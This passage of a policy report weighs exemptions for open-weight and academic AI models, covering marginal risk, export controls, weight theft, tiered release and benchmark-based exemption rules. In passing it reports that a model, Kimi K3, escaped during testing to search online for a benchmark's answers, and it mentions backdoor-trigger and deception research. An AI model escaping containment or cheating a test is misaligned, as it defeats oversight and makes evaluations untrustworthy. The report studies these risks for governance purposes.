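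It also tested models from mid-2025. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI added special protections against biological misuse to their strongest models, saying they could not rule out that the models would seriously help novices. By CAISI's measure, the open model GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, one of the OpenAI models with these protections. Overall ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, but if the precautions were justified for GPT-5.2, a reviewer would have good reason to closely examine a similarly capable open model.

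#### A baseline that moves

The method has another problem when developers use it to justify their own releases. Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps shifting. Each open model that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody reviews as a whole.

Moonshot's figures show how much the choice of baseline matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score of 81% is almost 48 percentage points higher than that of Kimi K3, which came out three months earlier. But it is lower than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's 85.7%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro adds no hacking ability if DeepSeek's model is the baseline. A regulator could avoid this problem by fixing the baseline at a date, or by leaving other AI models out of it, as California's SB 53 does when it excludes harm from information that people can find elsewhere.

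Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, and it will often favour the developer. But it doesn't justify exempting all open models, because someone has to measure each model's marginal risk before its weights are public.

### Foreign releases

The supply of Chinese open models weakens both the safety case and the economic case for an American review. According to Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow China.

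The argument is strong for most American open models today, because better Chinese ones are already available, but it fails when an American model would be the first open one at its level. Suppose an American company wanted to publish a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, a foreign equivalent would appear between March and June 2027. If regulators refused approval in December, attackers would go without the model's capabilities for three to six months, and defenders could use that time. Exempting open weights would give up this delay in the cases where American law could make a difference.

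China may not keep publishing its best models either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's July speech encouraged openness but also demanded that AI stay secure and controllable, and believes Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. An American exemption based on the expectation that Chinese models will always be available could remain in force after China stops publishing them.

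#### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Events since 2025 suggest which chokepoints are still available.

American export rules have so far not restricted open weights. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* explains that in January 2025 the Commerce Department created a category, 4E091, for the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration rescinded the wider rule that May, and Tech Policy Press reports that officials do not currently enforce the category. A new rule could require developers to get a licence before publishing weights, but it would raise the same free-speech problems as any licence to publish.

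On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to bar foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls almost three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The order's legal basis is uncertain because, as Lawfare points out, it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. But the order worked within hours because Anthropic ran the servers, and nobody could have carried it out for a model whose weights were already published.

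Chip controls slow the training of future models, whatever their licence, but some banned chips still get through. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3.

**Rented computers.** The strongest open models are too big for ordinary machines. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone take up:

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

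That is more memory than a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has, so most people who want to run the model have to rent equipment or pay a hosting company. Hosts could watch for attacks and close accounts, much as developers of closed models do. This control would not stop a government or a rich criminal group, and it will weaken as smaller models improve.

Just Security notes that export controls generally do little about domestic misuse because they concern what leaves the country. That is a reason to judge a dangerous model under a domestic review, where the attacker's nationality doesn't matter.

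#### Testing models from abroad

A government can also test a foreign model without any power over its developer. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The American and British institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, which gave companies a few days' warning before the planned release of the weights. CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release the year before, but the results stayed inside the government for months, according to a former State Department official writing in Just Security.

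If officials can assess a Chinese open model in a week, reviewing American ones need not take long either. MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that open models need neither a ban nor an exemption, and this position looks more practical as tests get faster.

### Theft from a university

Research exemptions raise different risks, because the model is supposed to stay in the laboratory. One risk is that someone copies the model's weights without permission. The thief can then use the model without safeguards, and the university may never find out.

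Sharing model weights only with researchers is hard. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models for non-commercial research to academics and others who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The licence still restricted how the models could be used, but anyone could download the files.

Universities also find it hard to keep secrets, because they give visitors and students accounts on shared machines and encourage people to work with colleagues abroad. In May 2020 intruders used logins stolen from researchers to break into academic supercomputers in several European countries, in some cases apparently to mine cryptocurrency. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which later provided the computers for Apertus, was one of the centres that closed outside access during the incident.

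A better-funded attacker would be harder to stop. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe 38 ways to steal a model and five levels of security for different attackers. They conclude that a developer could not yet reach the highest level, which would resist the most capable states, without help from national security agencies. Few universities could meet even the middle levels on a shared computing cluster.

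The damage from stealing a university's model weights depends on the model. Stealing Apertus would be pointless, because anyone can download it. Theft could do harm if the university has trained a dangerous new model, or if a company has lent it the weights of an unreleased model to study. In those cases, a research exemption should not remove the duty to protect the weights. SB 1047 would have kept that duty, unlike Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act.

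### Companies that shelter behind a university or non-profit

An exemption for universities or non-profits gives companies a reason to move work there. Technology companies have already benefited from copyright law's more generous treatment of research. In 2022 the writer Andy Baio called this "AI data laundering", and his main example was the image generator Stable Diffusion. The German non-profit LAION collected links to billions of images on the web, and researchers at a Munich university helped develop the model. The company Stability AI supplied computing power to both and built a commercial business on the result.

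In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled against the photographer Robert Kneschke, holding that LAION could rely on the copyright exception for scientific research even though companies also used its dataset. The court reached this decision partly because LAION published the dataset free of charge and Kneschke had not shown that a company controlled the organisation and got preferential access to its work.

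That test would be useful in an AI law, but a company could get around its second half by publishing the model. Suppose a company gives a university in New York a large computing cluster and lends it 50 engineers. They train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the university publishes the weights as research. The company then downloads them like everyone else. It has had no preferential access, and under New York's law the university can argue that it did only academic research. Nobody has to publish a safety report. If the exemption depended on who supplied the computing power and staff, the company's role would be easy to identify.

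Non-profit status is an even poorer guide, because it can change. OpenAI was a non-profit when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and set up a for-profit arm the next month. University projects can become commercial too. CAISI notes that researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, in 2019. By July 2026 the company's shares were worth about $65 billion.

No company appears to have been caught using a university to escape an AI safety rule, but this is little reassurance because current rules are too light to be worth escaping. Companies would have a much stronger motive to avoid a licensing rule if officials could refuse the licence.

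### Risks inside the laboratory

Accidents can happen before anyone releases or steals a model. Constantin reports that the incidents with Muse Spark and Kimi K3 both occurred during tests, and that Kimi K3 escaped to look for a benchmark's answers online. An exemption for research and testing would cover tests like these.

Academic researchers let models act as agents and train models to deceive so that they can study deception. Most of this work uses small or published models, so it adds little danger beyond what anyone could do at home. The risk rises when researchers give a capable agent access to the internet or teach a strong model skills that its developer left out. Laboratories can reduce this risk with fairly ordinary precautions, such as keeping the agent on an isolated network, and a law could mandate these precautions without requiring a licence for each experiment.

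Specialised scientific models are a more serious gap. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute developed with several universities and Nvidia in 2025, was trained on DNA instead of ordinary text and can write new genetic sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2 was trained with about a fiftieth of the computation that American rules set as the threshold for a frontier model. The team published the weights, but to make misuse harder, it left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. No American frontier law would have required that exclusion. Biden's 2023 order set a much lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Trump revoked the order. Removing the exemptions for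 academics and open weights would not affect models like Evo 2 unless legislators also brought back a threshold low enough to cover them.

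## Exemptions with conditions attached

Legislators can attach conditions to an exemption instead of granting it to every open-weight or academic model. In July 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. In 2024 the NTIA likewise advised the government to set criteria for which open-weight models need testing before publication. The main difficulty is choosing those criteria and deciding who applies them.

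### Antitrust protection in return for open models

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed a "safe harbor for open weights" that would protect companies from antitrust law, not from safety review. The leading AI companies want to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. To get the protection, a company would have to commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

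Companies would probably value the protection because, according to Just Security, the law is too unclear for their lawyers to let researchers contact counterparts at rival companies about security problems. In return, the public would get a regular supply of American open models. The Manhattan Institute notes that American open releases are currently voluntary one-offs that other developers cannot plan around.

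The trade could fail if companies were excused from publishing models that don't pass an evaluation, because a company that wanted to keep its weights secret would have little reason to make its model pass. A company could also meet the schedule with weak models unless the law defined "capable", for instance by limiting how far a model may trail the company's best one.

The trade also leaves out developers who do not want antitrust protection. A start-up could decline it and publish a dangerous model without any evaluation. To work as a safety measure, the proposal would therefore need to be paired with a testing rule for everyone else.

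### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that the better developers can show a model is safe, the more openly they could release it. Most models could still be open to everyone. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but was useful to science would go only to researchers with verified credentials. Biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank already work this way. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment for experimenting without holding the weights.

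Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods. A developer might present a safety case, which makes precise claims about a model's safety and uses evidence to argue for them. Özcan and colleagues also want specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to help write the tests, because the risks differ so much between fields. They accept that some future models may never qualify for open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

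One company already follows a similar approach voluntarily. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes releasing a model in stages, which can begin with monitored access for a few users, widen to the public and eventually reach open weights. At an intermediate stage, customers can fine-tune the model on the company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in that stage.

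The company tested its first open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before publishing them. Four outside organisations looked for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and hacking, and behaviour such as scheming or sabotage. The company also trained versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them for dangerous abilities. It concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

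That is a reasonable basis for releasing a model that is behind the frontier, but it does not show how to decide a harder case. Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence should move a model to the next stage, or how uncertainty should affect the decision. A regulator would have to use its own judgement on both questions until somebody wrote a standard.

Restricted downloads can also leak, as the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model did. If one recipient leaks a model from a restricted tier, the public gets a model that failed the test for open release. For the most dangerous models, a sandbox is therefore much safer than a download.

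### Conditions for scientific research

Atkinson would limit special treatment to research that meets four conditions:

- the institution is a non-profit;
- its main purpose is scientific research, not product development;
- it releases everything for non-commercial use only, under licences that require others to share their versions on the same terms;
- only verified researchers get access.

Anyone else could ask "an appropriate democratic body" for an exemption and explain why they need it. Atkinson would also make hosting websites responsible for what they distribute. This would include removing improperly licensed material if the uploader does not correct the licence.

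Atkinson designed these conditions mainly for copyright, privacy and contract law. A laboratory that trained only on licensed or public-domain data could release its work on any terms, because it would not need the exemption. Legislators who borrowed the conditions for an AI licensing law would have to add safety conditions, since a non-profit can train a model that helps people build weapons. The obvious additions would be a duty to protect the weights and a limit on capability.

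The conditions would exclude most of what people now call open AI research. Apertus would fail at least two of them, because anyone may download it and its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. The EU's open-source exemption, by contrast, requires a licence that lets anyone use and redistribute the model, so a university could not meet both sets of terms with the same release.

Atkinson doubts that a ban on commercial or military use would deter many researchers. That is plausible for a group that only wants to study a model, but less so for scientists who work with companies or have no institution to vouch for them. Atkinson also concedes that enforcement would be hard. Companies already train on data collected by the non-profit Common Crawl, which presents its work as a service to research but lets anyone use the data.

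### Exempting models that add no new capability

A marginal-capability rule exempts a model that is no more capable than those already public, which turns the idea of marginal risk into a pass-or-fail test for developers. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), contains two such rules.

Under the first exemption, a developer does not have to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

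The second reduces the duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares its model with a reference model and must meet three conditions:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the risk in question;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant short benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- it knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

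The developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If it succeeds, it can skip outside evaluation for that risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that it may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety work. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gave the example of a company that shows that its largest model is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one.

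#### A worked example

Suppose a law requires a review before anyone publishes a model, but exempts models that score at least 5 points below the best published model on both a hacking test and a biology test. The best published model scores 60 for hacking and 40 for biology, so an exempt model can score at most 55 and 35. A foreign company then publishes a model that scores 75 and 44, which raises the limits to 70 and 39.

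| Model | Hacking | Biology | Before the foreign release | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University's | 35 | 20 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Start-up's | 58 | 30 | Review | Exempt |
| Large company's | 68 | 45 | Review | Review, because of biology |

The start-up's model has not changed, but it no longer needs a review. This is partly reasonable because an attacker can download the stronger foreign model anyway. The large company's model still needs a review because it contains more knowledge of biology than any public model. If the law had required tests only for hacking ability, that model would have become exempt too.

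A foreign developer has raised the limit even though no official has decided that the new level is acceptable. If the next foreign model scores 90 for hacking, the limit rises to 85. Because China leads in open models, this could happen often.

Legislators could fix the baseline at a certain date. The start-up would then need a review even though a stronger model was already public, and the review would protect almost nobody. Legislators could instead add a ceiling, so that any model scoring above, say, 80 for hacking needed a review whatever else was available. Or they could let a foreign model raise the baseline only after officials had tested it, and the testing need not take long.

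The EU's second rule is closer to this last option. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through a full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about that model, including details that published weights may not reveal. A new Chinese release would therefore not automatically relax this rule, but it could immediately relax the one on theft.

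If the reference model later loses its status as safe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment it skipped. This works for a closed model because the developer can still restrict or withdraw it, but an open model's weights would have spread before the assessment took place.

Scores also do not always reflect how easy a model is to misuse. A model that runs on a laptop may be more dangerous than one with the same score that needs a rented server, because no hosting company can watch what people do with it. Thinking Machines considered this kind of accessibility when it assessed Inkling, and a law could also account for it, for example by comparing a model only with public models of similar size.

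### Helping researchers without exempting them

Researchers often want access to other people's models or enough computing power to train their own. An exemption provides neither.

#### Controlled access to closed models

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires developers to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. The access must include the version with the fewest safeguards and, if available, the model's written reasoning. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

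These protections address a long-standing complaint. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a March 2024 letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour for outside evaluation of AI. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software already had such protection.

Controlled access lets researchers study whether safeguards work and what a frontier model can do without them. If the developer also reveals the model's internal activity, they can study how the model reaches its answers. But the developer chooses the evaluators, although it must publish its criteria. The Code's provision also covers only work on systemic risk, so a linguist studying grammar would have no claim to access. Controlled access cannot replace a permanent copy of the weights, which lets other scientists repeat an experiment years later.

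#### Public computing clusters

A public cluster lets universities train models from scratch, so they can change the training data and see what happens. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering dangerous biology needed this kind of control. California's planned CalCompute cluster has a similar purpose. If each chip ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the 9 million GPU-hours allocated to Apertus 1.5 could provide:

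9 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A single training run of that size would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk but reach only about an eighth of the usual American threshold. A cluster therefore cannot replace access to the strongest commercial models, and it can also bring a university under the rules it wants to be exempt from.

#### Small analogues of frontier models

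Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that any laboratory releasing a frontier model also publish a small "analog" of it. It would have 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters and learn from the same data, then from the large model's outputs. The laboratory would publish it under a permissive licence one to three months after the large model, following a security check.

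The proposal depends on whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers took a model of 0.5 billion parameters with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour and found an adjustment to its internal activity that suppressed the behaviour. When they transferred the adjustment to models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger went from working almost every time to working less than 5% of the time. Another team transferred similar adjustments from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to one of 8 billion.

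This is encouraging for research on how models work, but the largest of these models is still much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only at frontier scale. An analogue would be good for developing a method to detect deception, for example, but could not show that the frontier model was honest. It would be even less useful for measuring how well the frontier model can hack.

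They estimate that an analogue with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. That looks too low if the analogue must learn from all the same data. By the usual formula, a model with 2% of the parameters, trained on the same text, needs 2% of the compute. For a $100 million training run, that is about $2 million. A large company could easily afford this, but it would be a noticeable expense for a start-up with one frontier model.

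### Comparing the designs

The four conditional designs put the burden in different places:

| Design | Cost to a small developer | Protection against an irreversible release | Regulator's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust trade | None unless it claims the protection | Only for models released under the trade | Modest, mostly over evaluations and schedules |
| Tiered release | High for a model near a threshold | Strong if the tests are good | Wide |
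| Research conditions | Little money, but no public or commercial release | Strong until somebody leaks the weights | Narrow, except for petitions |
| Marginal-capability rule | Low for a model well below the baseline | Weakens as the baseline rises | Narrow once officials have chosen the tests and baseline |

The Future Society estimated that internal and external evaluations of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would cost about €464,000, or 9% of the budget of a laboratory with €5 million a year, which gives a rough idea of what tiered release could cost. A marginal-capability rule could spare most small developers that expense, because a few short benchmarks would show that their models were well below the limit. Legislators could combine the two designs by using the short tests to clear weak models and requiring the full review only for the rest. With a fixed ceiling, this combination looks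 better than either design alone.

An exemption that requires outside testing would still depend on having enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that if a review lapses when the evaluator misses its deadline, it binds developers only as far as the evaluator has the staff to keep up. The EU's code has a similar gap. The Berlin think tank interface proposed letting developers go without an outside assessor only if a four-week search found nobody qualified, and the code's final text gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

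A missed testing deadline matters more for an open model, because its release cannot be reversed. A law could let closed models go ahead under monitoring while open ones waited for their test results. But an indefinite wait would be hard on a small developer and, in the United States, vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The law would need to set a final deadline for open models too, and give testers enough money to meet it.
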